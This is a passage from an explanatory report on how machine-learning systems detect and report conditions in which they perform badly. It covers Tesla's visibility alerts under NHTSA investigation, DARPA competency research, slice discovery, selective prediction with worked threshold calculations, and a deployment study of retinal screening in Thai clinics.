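Tesla could make the monitor warn earlier by making it more sensitive, but it would then give more needless alerts. In a hypothetical example, the monitor produces a degradation score between 0 and 1, which rises by 0.1 each second as the car drives into thickening fog. A threshold of 0.3 would trigger the alert after three seconds, and a threshold of 0.8 would trigger it after eight, by which time a car travelling at 70 mph would be another 156 metres into the fog. If shadows and spray in clear weather pushed the score above 0.3 twice an hour but above 0.8 only once in 100 hours, the lower threshold would produce about 200 needless alerts every 100 hours instead of one.

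Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that the cameras really are impaired, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of a needless alert. Alerting is the better choice when the expected cost of silence, p × M, exceeds the expected cost of the alert, (1 − p) × F. This rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a needless alert, the monitor should alert the driver whenever p is above 1%. The formula treats F, the harm from a needless alert, as fixed, but that harm grows with the number of needless alerts because drivers stop paying attention.

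Needless braking is worse than a needless message because a driver behind may hit the car. If a miss were only four times as bad as a false braking event, the threshold for braking would be 20%. A car can use both thresholds, alerting the driver on weak evidence and slowing down on stronger evidence. NHTSA has required Tesla to describe, for each public update since 1 April 2023, any changes meant to reduce false detections and false braking in poor visibility, and any effect on the rate of missed or correct detections.

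There is also a good reason for a monitor to delay an alert. In both letters, the agency defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle "cannot clear", and notes that wipers may clear general rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. A splash that disappears with the next stroke of the wiper does not need an alert. But the delay also means a later warning for the driver when an obstruction doesn't clear.

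A manufacturer can also make alerts less annoying by making them milder, without changing the threshold. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking at the road can hear a chime but may not notice a yellow message on a screen. If the software detected fog as often as before, its counts of true and false alarms would stay the same even if fewer drivers responded. NHTSA has asked what led to the change and whether Tesla tested its effect on drivers' ability to recognise the need to intervene. Tesla's reasons are not public, and the agency has not found that the change contributed to any crash.

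### Tesla's position

Tesla mainly argues that the driver is in charge. In April 2024 it told NHTSA that it uses its owner's manual, on-screen messages and YouTube video to tell drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant and in control, according to an e-mail attached to the agency's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

The argument is stronger for fog than for glare or a dirty lens, because a driver can see fog through the windscreen but cannot tell how badly low sun is affecting a camera mounted elsewhere. The agency also worries that drivers may not realise they are responsible for choosing suitable conditions for FSD.

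Tesla's public statements could add to that confusion. A company post claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that it could operate "in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Both statements are a kind of condition report, since they tell drivers which conditions the system can handle. NHTSA included both among 15 examples and asked Tesla whether each was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, had already asked Tesla how its instruction to stay attentive at all times fitted with its "conflicting public statements".

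On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. When the preliminary evaluation closed in March 2026, NHTSA did not know which vehicles had the updated system. It has since asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, and its view on whether the capability would have helped in each crash.

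Even if the claim is correct, it covers only glare, not fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera. Better perception could also make the monitor's alarm threshold outdated, and NHTSA asked whether Tesla had adjusted its thresholds because of the new capability.

Tesla's most disputed choice is its removal of radar. Musk told Electrek that ordinary radar adds more noise than signal and that cameras alone are safer, but conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better. Radar can also help a monitor detect failures, because if the radar detects a car ahead and the cameras do not, the disagreement is evidence that something is wrong. A monitor that has only camera images must infer the problem from images that fog has already degraded.

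Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's reporter thinks it almost certainly contains evidence that radar catches things cameras miss, but the document is not public and the reporter is guessing from its title.

### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to 23 September. The eight include requests about the alerts before each crash, the "Radar Saves Us" material and the changes meant to reduce false braking. Answers about recognised conditions, performance in fog and glare, the colour of the alert and the counts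 of true and false alarms were still due on 12 August.

As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public answer from Tesla, no recall over the visibility warnings and no decision to close the case. Tesla recalled nearly 3 million vehicles in August, but over doors that may be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*).

Tesla may have met both deadlines without outsiders being able to tell. When it answered the first set of questions, Tesla asked the agency in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use it to improve their own vehicles. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). If Tesla makes the same request this time, it could give the agency detection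 distances for fog and glare without drivers ever seeing them.

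## Can a machine be built to name the conditions in which it performs badly?

The US regulator had to ask Tesla which visibility conditions its monitor fails to recognise. DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme tried to make learning systems report such conditions themselves. According to DARPA, existing systems could not communicate their strategy for a task, how completely they had been trained for it, what might influence their actions, or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions.

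DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reported. *DARPA trying to make autonomous systems more trustworthy* lists three parts of the research: a system would record its experiences during tasks, summarise its behaviour into general strategies, and learn to describe those strategies and its expected performance to a person. A drone, for instance, might record its flights over snow, identify that it stays low on them, and report this habit with an estimate that it loses its target one time in three when it does so. DARPA awarded four contracts worth $20.9 million, according to StratML, and the programme has since ended.

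### A network that estimates distances

BAE Systems, a defence company, built one of the programme's systems. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes how the system assessed a neural network that estimates the distance to obstacles in front of a simulated car. An obstacle within 8 metres requires a manoeuvre. The engineers generated 80,000 images in a robot simulator, in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

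They then recorded how well the network did on the training images and which strategy it used, where a strategy is a group of similar activation patterns inside the network. Suppose the network usually uses strategy 1 in the dark and uses strategy 8 only in sunshine. If strategy 8 appears at night, the network is probably processing the image incorrectly.

A hierarchical Dirichlet process turned these records into a set of conditions. It is a type of topic model, a statistical method developed for text. When applied to newspaper articles, a topic model groups words that tend to occur together, such as "goal", "referee" and "league", into topics. It then describes each article as a mixture of topics, perhaps 80% football and 20% finance. With a Dirichlet process, nobody has to choose the number of topics in advance, because the model can add one when the existing topics fit the data badly.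 "Hierarchical" means that all the articles share one list of topics and differ only in the proportions.

BAE's system treats images as articles and conditions as topics, so an image might be 70% darkness and 30% rain. The engineers included the strategy and performance records when they fitted the topic model, which steered it towards conditions that affect the network. Without those records, it might have sorted the scenes by the colour of the buildings, which could be irrelevant to the distance estimates.

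Further models then predict the network's strategy and performance from the mixture of conditions in a new image. By comparing the conditions in which the network does well and badly, the system can produce a warning, for example that darkness may cause the network to misjudge the distance to an embankment. BAE used four measures:

| What BAE measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the conditions governing performance that the system identified | Over 95% |
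| How often it predicted the network's strategy correctly | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution over strategies |
| How often its performance estimate fell within the expected band | 80% using a summary of a few conditions, 99% using the full set |
| Whether the network meets an operator's requirement ("reliability") | No score given |

The 100% is for an easier task than the 90%, because a forecast that the network will use strategy 1 in 70% of dark scenes can be correct without identifying the strategy for any particular scene. The third row matters more to a user. People can read a summary such as "worse in the dark", but estimates based on such summaries were right only 80% of the time. Reaching 99% required the full mixture of conditions, which is more useful to software than to a driver.

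In Planer and Sierchio's example of reliability, an operator requires the network to detect 99% of obstacles in sunshine in time to avoid them. The system detects that it is sunny, estimates the chance that the network will misclassify a close obstacle as safely distant, and suggests an alternative if that chance is too high. The paper sets the trigger at a likelihood of failure above 99%, which looks like a slip, because enforcing the operator's requirement would mean acting once the chance of failure passed 1%.

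### A condition that nobody simulated

BAE's engineers chose the conditions, generated the images and scored the results. They could calculate that the system had found over 95% of the governing conditions only because they had a list of those conditions to check its findings against, and nobody has such a list for a real road.

Measuring competence on the training images is another weakness, because networks usually make fewer errors on images they have learned from. Suppose a network is 99% accurate on its training images in both sunshine and snow, but on new images it is 95% accurate in sunshine and 70% accurate in snow. A system that had only the training results would miss the effect of snow.

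If the car meets a sandstorm and nobody had simulated one, the topic model has to describe the image using the topics it has, so it might describe the sandstorm as half dusk and half snow. The next model would predict performance from that mixture as it would from any other.

Planer and Sierchio compare the description of each new image with those of the training images and flag any that differ enough. The first version of BAE's software, delivered in July 2020, could already detect an environment for which a system had no training, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. If the training images included no sandstorms, the software could report during one that the network has no record in such conditions. A car could treat that warning as a reason to hand over control, but the warning wouldn't name the sandstorm or estimate the loss of accuracy.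 The 2022 paper doesn't report how often the flag works. One way to test it would be to leave every snowy image out of training and count how many the system flags.

When a machine can't judge its own competence, a person can do it instead. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a robot that compares its surroundings with places it has already seen and asks a human for feedback if none is similar enough. The paper tests the method on images that a robot had recorded in an office building, where the task was to find people. The human told the robot that it was competent in the corridors but not in a lab room, where desks and chairs hid people. On a second pass through the same rooms, the robot no longer needed to ask.

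Burghouts and colleagues also designed a version that accepts statements in words, such as "not competent in nature environments". It can apply this statement to a park it has never seen, because parks look like forests and the word "forest" is close in meaning to "nature". But in both versions, a person has to discover the weakness first.

### Estimating the chance of completing a task

Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for failure, as it was for SelfOracle. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, assess more directly whether a machine can achieve what its user wants. Their framework, factorized machine self-confidence, divides competence into five parts and scores each separately. Their example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them:

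| Part | Question about the truck |
|---|---|
| User intent | Has the software translated the dispatcher's wishes into the right goal? |
| Model quality | Do its predictions about the roads and the gang match what happens? |
| Solver quality | Is its route planning good enough, given its limited computing time? |
| Expected outcome | Will the planned trip meet the dispatcher's standard? |
| Past experience | How did similar deliveries go? |

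Separate scores help the dispatcher decide what to do. More computing time can fix a poor route plan, but it can't help if the gang controls the only road.

To score the expected outcome, the software simulates the delivery many times and compares the results with the dispatcher's standard. Let U be the average amount by which the runs beat the standard, counting the failures as zero, and let L be the average shortfall, counting the successes as zero. In its simplest form, the score is:

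(U − L) / (U + L)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the doughnuts must arrive within 60 minutes, and the truck arrives 5 minutes early in eight of ten simulated runs and 5 minutes late in the other two. Then U is 0.8 × 5 = 4, L is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the score is 0.6. If the truck is 20 minutes late in those two runs instead, L rises to 4 and the score falls to 0. The truck is on time in 80% of runs in both cases, so users shouldn't read the score as a probability of success.

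Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed calculations only for expected outcome and solver quality. The outcome score also depends on the simulation being right. They note that designers might overlook, for example, how unusual weather affects the roadside sensors that track the gang. If the simulation leaves this out, the simulated deliveries will go equally well in any weather, so the score will be no lower in a storm.

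### Reassessing after a surprise

In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) proposed event-triggered outcome assessment, in which a robot re-estimates its chance of success during a task when its observations depart from its predictions. The robot measures this departure with a surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of everything less likely than what it observed. For example, a robot might predict a 60% chance of seeing no craters, 30% for one crater, 8% for two and 2% for three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.02. The researchers set the threshold at 0.05, so two craters would trigger a new assessment and one would not.

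The researchers tested the method in a simulated 50-by-50 grid, where a robot had to deliver cargo to one of three goals. Driving over craters damaged the robot, and enough damage ended the attempt. Dust degraded its sensors and made its movements less predictable. In the static version, the obstacles stayed where the robot's map showed them. In the dynamic version, the researchers moved them at step 10 without updating the map.

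The experiment compared a random choice of goal, a single assessment at the start, and event-triggered assessment, which allowed the robot to change its goal on the way. The robot made 100 attempts with each method in each version of the simulated world. In the static world, both kinds of assessment led to more deliveries than the random choice and did not differ from each other. In the dynamic world, event-triggered assessment led to more deliveries than either alternative, with p-values of 0.0001 or less. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the p-values don't measure how many more deliveries the robot completed. The test was also made easier by the robot's internal model, which was an exact copy of the simulated world apart from obstacles the robot didn't know about.

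Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, repeated the surprise measurement on a real robot, using sandbags as rough ground and a cardboard box to block the path. A score near 1 means that events matched the robot's predictions, and each figure is an average over 20 runs:

| Situation | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the robot expected | 0.88 | 0.91 |
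| Rough ground that it did not expect | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path that it did not expect | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the surprises stood out less in reality. New assessments were also slow, because the software had to run a detailed simulator several times. In the simulation tests, checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, but each new assessment took about 46 seconds, long enough for a car at 95 km/h to travel 1.2 kilometres.

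The method also needs a robot that can detect what has changed. The researchers attached visual tags to the box so the camera could identify it, and they acknowledge that a robot may not be able to recognise an obstacle without them. In a demonstration with a human supervisor, the robot reported "very bad confidence" when the box blocked its path. This report was enough for the supervisor to take over, but it did not state the cause.

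### Finding weak conditions in a model's mistakes

Another way to find conditions that nobody listed is to look for what the model's errors have in common. Researchers call this slice discovery, where a slice is a coherent group of examples that a model tends to get wrong. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, presents a method that describes the slices in ordinary language.

First, a language model generates descriptions of what might be difficult for an object detector, such as a bicycle at night or one lying on the ground. It generates more descriptions from captions of the images. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description only if the detector's errors become more frequent as the score rises.

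This check rules out some plausible guesses. The guess about dumpsters that look like trucks passed, but the one about very distant cars failed because the errors followed no consistent trend. The guess about cars largely hidden by trees had too few examples to decide. A condition report should include such gaps, and *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes a test procedure for driving systems that states where the evidence is insufficient.

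Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 21 weak slices for object detection, which three experts defined using the errors of several models on about 12,000 images. On average, 73% of the method's ten top-ranked examples for a slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. Suggestions from the language model's general knowledge alone reached 62%, while those from the image captions reached 21%. Much of the success therefore came from knowing what is hard for detectors in general. The benchmark may favour such knowledge because it pools the errors of several models, which gives more weight to weaknesses they share. It is also cleaner than real data, because the researchers replaced the models' predictions outside the chosen slices with correct answers.

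In real data, some apparent model errors are really errors in the labels. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a human check of 100 apparent failures by a vision-language model. Only 45 were clear model errors. In 37 cases the stored label contradicted the image, and the other 18 were ambiguous. A slice built from mislabelled cases might identify conditions in which the human labellers, rather than the model, made mistakes.

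Slice discovery also can't find a condition that is missing from the data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a more active search, in which a stronger model tests a smaller one with questions, groups its new failures, and keeps a catalogue of weaknesses with a severity score for each. The researchers supplied some initial guesses about these weaknesses. Over several rounds, the stronger model rewrote all of them and added kinds of failure that none had covered, such as gibberish arithmetic. This search can find conditions missing from an existing dataset, but only if the stronger model's questions cover them.

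### Mapping combinations of conditions

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (November 2026), Li, Cao and colleagues offer a way to map the weather conditions in which a detector works, without testing every combination of them. They edited fog, darkness, rain and snow onto 7,481 real road images and required each detector to reach 0.65 on F1, a score that penalises both missed vehicles and false detections. Three conditions at nine levels each produce 9³ = 729 combinations to test.

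Their method tests a few mixtures, then estimates the results for the rest and how uncertain each estimate is. It next runs the test predicted to settle the most remaining pass-or-fail questions. It needed about 69 tests on average, and in 188 of 190 trials it kept both missed failures and false alarms to 5% or less. In each of the other two trials, the detector failed in only a few mixtures and the method missed one of them.

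The maps differed greatly between the three detectors, which met the requirement in 3,007, 2,266 and 489 of the 4,201 mixtures. In one combination of moderate fog and the darkest setting, the detector with the best score in clear weather was the only one to fail. A map made for one detector gave the wrong answer about another 34.5% of the time, while a detector's own map was wrong 0.95% of the time. Part of this gap reflects differences in overall quality, since a shared map adjusted for those differences was wrong 12.3% of the time with the same amount of testing. Even so, a warning based on which conditions are hard for detectors in general would often have been wrong about a particular detector.

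The results are less precise for a single new image. For images from a route where the detector had already been tested, the method correctly predicted 78% of the pass-or-fail results without any new tests and 82% after four new tests. Li and colleagues leave open whether the maps hold for natural weather on a new route.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) proposed a broader kind of map, called a competence envelope. It is the set of operating conditions in which both a model's predictions and the explanations for them remain trustworthy. The paper considers four kinds of stress: changing data, scarce training data, contaminated data and limited computing resources.

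An experiment tested the idea on 30,066 Telegram messages, using a model that predicted which ones people would forward widely. The model's coverage, how often its predicted set of answers contained the correct one, fell from 93% in January to 82% by May as the news changed. Scarce training data barely affected coverage but made the explanations unstable. The model failed a different test under each stress, so a combination of stresses could quickly shrink the range of conditions in which it works reliably.

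The researchers had also expected stresses to make each other worse. But when they combined scarce data with wrong labels, the increases in error roughly added up, both in the Telegram data and in two other datasets. They acknowledge that their strongest hypothesis failed. Even if the effects only add up, two stresses together can push a model over a limit that it would stay within under either one alone. The experiment tested neither fog nor darkness, so it does not show whether their effects also add up.

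The paper also contains a proof that is relevant to the sandstorm. Two models can be identical except that one gives a large weight to a feature that is zero in every test input. Their predictions on the test data are then the same, so their accuracy, calibration and coverage are too. If the feature is nonzero in use, the model with the large weight can fail. In the paper's demonstration, accuracy fell from 82% to 41%. Likewise, no score that BAE calculated from its simulated images could rule out a weakness that only a sandstorm would expose.

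Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that someone has to examine how the model reaches its answers, where the extra weight would be visible. Their measure compares the model's sensitivities with those of a reference, so the inspector needs a reference they already trust. An inspector who found an unexplained weight would still have to work out which real condition could activate it. A customer who can only send inputs to a model and receive its answers can't make this check, and would have to rely on the vendor or on an auditor with access to the model's internals.

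## Does declining uncertain inputs still work when conditions change?

A customer who can't inspect a model's internals can still refuse to rely on its least certain answers. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise it declines, and a person or another system handles the input. Researchers have studied this since the 1950s, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. One of their examples is a self-driving car that disengages and alerts the driver when its network is too uncertain about how to respond.

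Unlike a written operating limit, declining uncertain inputs doesn't require anyone to anticipate the conditions in which the model performs poorly. The model will decline more images during a sandstorm that no engineer simulated, as long as the storm lowers its confidence. Otherwise, it will keep answering.

### The cost of an error and the cost of declining

Two figures describe a selective model. The answer rate is the share of inputs that it answers, and the selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. If c(x) is the confidence for input x and t is the threshold, then:

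answer rate = P(c(x) ≥ t)

selective risk = P(answer is wrong | c(x) ≥ t)

Raising the confidence threshold lowers the answer rate. It also lowers the selective risk if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Most papers call the answer rate "coverage", which means something else in conformal prediction.

As with a visibility alert, the best threshold depends on the costs. Suppose that a wrong answer costs E, declining costs D, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability c of being right, giving it costs (1 − c) × E on average. Answering is cheaper than declining when (1 − c) × E < D, which rearranges to:

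c > 1 − D / E

Under Chow's rule, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as declining. If declining is as bad as a wrong answer, the model should always answer.

The rule requires the true probability of being right under current conditions, so a model that uses its own confidence instead must be well calibrated under those conditions. The rule also requires numbers for how bad a wrong answer is and how bad declining is, and Geifman and El-Yaniv doubted that anyone could sensibly choose such a number for disengaging an autopilot.

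### A guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv's alternative lets the user choose a maximum error rate, r*, and a small probability δ that the method will miss it. The algorithm sorts a set of labelled examples by the model's confidence and then searches for the lowest threshold that is safe. At each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the examples above it and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below r*, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, so that the model can answer more often. If not, it tries a higher one. The final threshold satisfies:

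P(selective risk > r*) < δ

The confidence only has to rank the answers, but if it ranks them poorly, the answer rate will be low or the bound will miss the target.

The bound b comes from the binomial distribution. If the model makes k errors in n answers, b is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be δ. With no errors, this reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% with δ = 0.001 takes at least 688 answers without a mistake. The algorithm tests several thresholds and has to divide δ among them. With 5,000 labelled examples, it divides δ by 13, which raises the minimum to 943.

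On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network got about 6.5% of the test images wrong when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, it answered 78.6% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they guaranteed a 2% error rate while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses.

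The guarantees for declining uncertain inputs assume that the labelled examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive later. A threshold chosen using examples from clear days therefore has no guarantee in fog. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers, relies on a similar assumption.

Adding foggy scenes to the labelled examples has limited benefit because the guarantee covers only the average error rate. As with calibration, a good average can hide many errors in fog. A separate guarantee for fog needs enough foggy examples. If 250 of the 5,000 labelled scenes are foggy and the model answers every one correctly, the upper bound on its error rate in fog is still 2.7%, even with a single threshold fixed in advance.

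### Two kinds of fog

The following example is invented. A model is 95% accurate in clear weather, and engineers choose a threshold there that gives a 2% error rate at an 80% answer rate. The model then meets two kinds of fog, and its accuracy on all scenes falls to 60% in both. In one kind, its confidence falls too. In the other, its confidence stays as high as on a clear day. The table shows what happens in 1,000 scenes of each type:

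| | Clear weather | Fog that lowers confidence | Fog that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes answered | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 300 |
| Answer rate | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 2% | 2% | 37.5% |
| Total cost, if declining costs 1 and an error costs 10 | 360 | 840 | 3,200 |

When the model's confidence falls, it declines 80% of scenes instead of 20%. This inconveniences the user, but the remaining answers are as reliable as before. Anyone who records how often the model answers can also detect the change without knowing any correct answers.

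When confidence doesn't fall, the model still answers for 80% of scenes, but more than a third of its answers are wrong. Declining every scene would have resulted in a penalty of 1,000, so the user would have been better off not using the model. The threshold is the same in all three columns, and nothing in the model's output distinguishes the last column from the first.

### Question answering on unfamiliar text

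Real shifts often fall between these two extremes. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) found this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* with BERT, a language model now several generations old. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to find each answer in its passage. They then tested it on an equal mix of questions from SQuAD and one of five other sets, which included news articles and trivia. When BERT answered every question, it got 81% right on SQuAD but only 18% to 48% on the other sets.

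BERT's confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in its accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, its answers were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. With any single confidence threshold, BERT therefore answered too many of the unfamiliar questions relative to the familiar ones.

To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It used seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained one version on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus one of the other sets, which was never the set used in the test. The results are averages over all 20 pairings:

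| How the system chose which questions to answer | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect choice among the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator trained on some shifted data did best, but training without such data still gave 5.4 points of its 7.8-point advantage at 80% accuracy. All the methods fell far short of choosing perfectly which inputs to decline, especially at 90% accuracy.

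The calibrator may succeed partly by recognising the condition. Passage length varies greatly between the sets, and when Kamath and colleagues removed it from the calibrator's inputs, the share of questions it answered at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Extra training data helped most between two sets that both used web page snippets, while no other set helped much with questions that required combining several facts. A car's calibrator might likewise learn something about sleet from rain, but little about glare.

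When all the test questions came from one source, familiar or unfamiliar, BERT's probabilities ranked the answers almost as well as the calibrator did. The problem was comparing answers from different sources. But even if a model ranks its answers well in fog, a threshold set in clear weather may be unsafe there. Someone would still have to set a new one using labelled examples from fog.

### When declining makes a group worse off

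Declining can also help some groups of inputs much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. One task is to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated.

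In all five collections, average accuracy rose as the model declined more inputs, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, declining half the inputs raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the task was to identify hair colour, declining more inputs lowered the worst group's accuracy.

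Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the answers with margins closest to zero and keeps the confident ones, right or wrong. If most of a group's answers are wrong, so that its margins lie mostly below zero, the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, declining more inputs raises accuracy that started above 50% and lowers accuracy that started below it.

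Two hypothetical groups of inputs, whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, illustrate the effect. In the first group, the average margin is 1.25 and the model starts at 89% accuracy. Declining inputs with confidence below 1 raises accuracy on the remaining inputs to 98%. In the second group, where the average margin is −0.25, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, and the model still answers a third of the inputs with high confidence.

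Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that makes the model's accuracy more equal across groups before it declines any inputs. They trained new models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst, and declining then improved accuracy in every group. However, someone must label the groups before training, which removes much of the appeal of a method that was supposed to work without a list of conditions.

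### Tests on newer models

Later work has found similar failures with more gradual shifts. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers on images with five levels of corruption, and on cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the shift grew, accuracy at each answer rate fell further below what a perfect choice of inputs would have achieved. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when images get worse, but the widening gap means that the classifiers also became worse at choosing which images to decline.

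Declining half of all inputs is rarely practical, so *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) examined the effect of having a text classifier decline only the 1% to 15% of inputs it was least certain about. This consistently improved performance on familiar kinds of text, though less in Hindi than in languages with more training data. When the language and domain changed, the improvements were smaller and less stable.

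*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini answered questions about videos before and after researchers removed two-thirds of the frames. Gemini's confidence shifted only modestly, although it had much less evidence. Declining the least confident answers still reduced errors as long as the number of frames stayed fixed. The paper therefore proposes limits based on how much evidence the model has, in addition to its confidence.

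Developers can also train a language model to say that it doesn't know. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of this training comes largely from better answers, and much less from better decisions about when to decline. For example, if training raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, and the model then declines a fifth of the questions at random, its selective risk falls from 20% to 10% entirely because its answers improved. A fair test compares the trained model's selective risk with its error rate when it has to answer every question.

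No method can guarantee a low error rate on every input after any possible shift. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises theoretical results showing that a guarantee requires either assumptions about the shift or allowing the model to decline. In one line of this theory, the learner can reject an entire new distribution, which is closer to reporting a condition that degrades performance than declining inputs one at a time is.

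Engineers can also update the threshold as conditions change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a method for language models that make decisions in one set of conditions after another. The method aims to keep the selective risk below a limit in each set, using labelled examples that may arrive after that set ends. Labels that arrive after a spell of fog can improve the threshold for the next spell, but not for the one that has ended. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) includes a harder sequence for such methods, in which 30,000 questions alternate between two datasets, so a threshold that suits one dataset may soon be wrong for the other.

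### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

These experiments measure errors and refusals, but seldom the problems a refusal causes for the person affected. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied this in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses were using a Google system to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness.

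Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses used to send photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, and results could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, with over 90% accuracy. To protect that accuracy, its designers made it reject photographs below a certain quality. Nurses often photographed dozens of patients an hour in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs.

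Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected one showed no disease. Image quality is only a proxy for the chance of a wrong answer. A photograph with one dark corner may still show a leaking blood vessel clearly enough to justify a referral.

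Thailand's goal was to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million people. If one screening in five led to a referral because of a rejected photograph, roughly 540,000 people a year would need an appointment, or about 2,700 per specialist. The share of patients referred could also be higher than the share of photographs rejected. If a nurse photographs both eyes and each photograph has an independent one-in-five chance of rejection, 36% of patients will have at least one rejected.

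The researchers responded by reducing the burden of a rejection. Eye specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records, and patients were no longer referred automatically, which saved some of them an unnecessary journey (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This lowered D in Chow's rule, so a strict threshold became easier to justify.

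Google's researchers and their Thai partners also tested the system at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, and found it 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). Specialists checked every photograph as a safeguard. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, but this figure combines referrals for disease, poor vision and ungradable photographs.

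### What later screening programmes did

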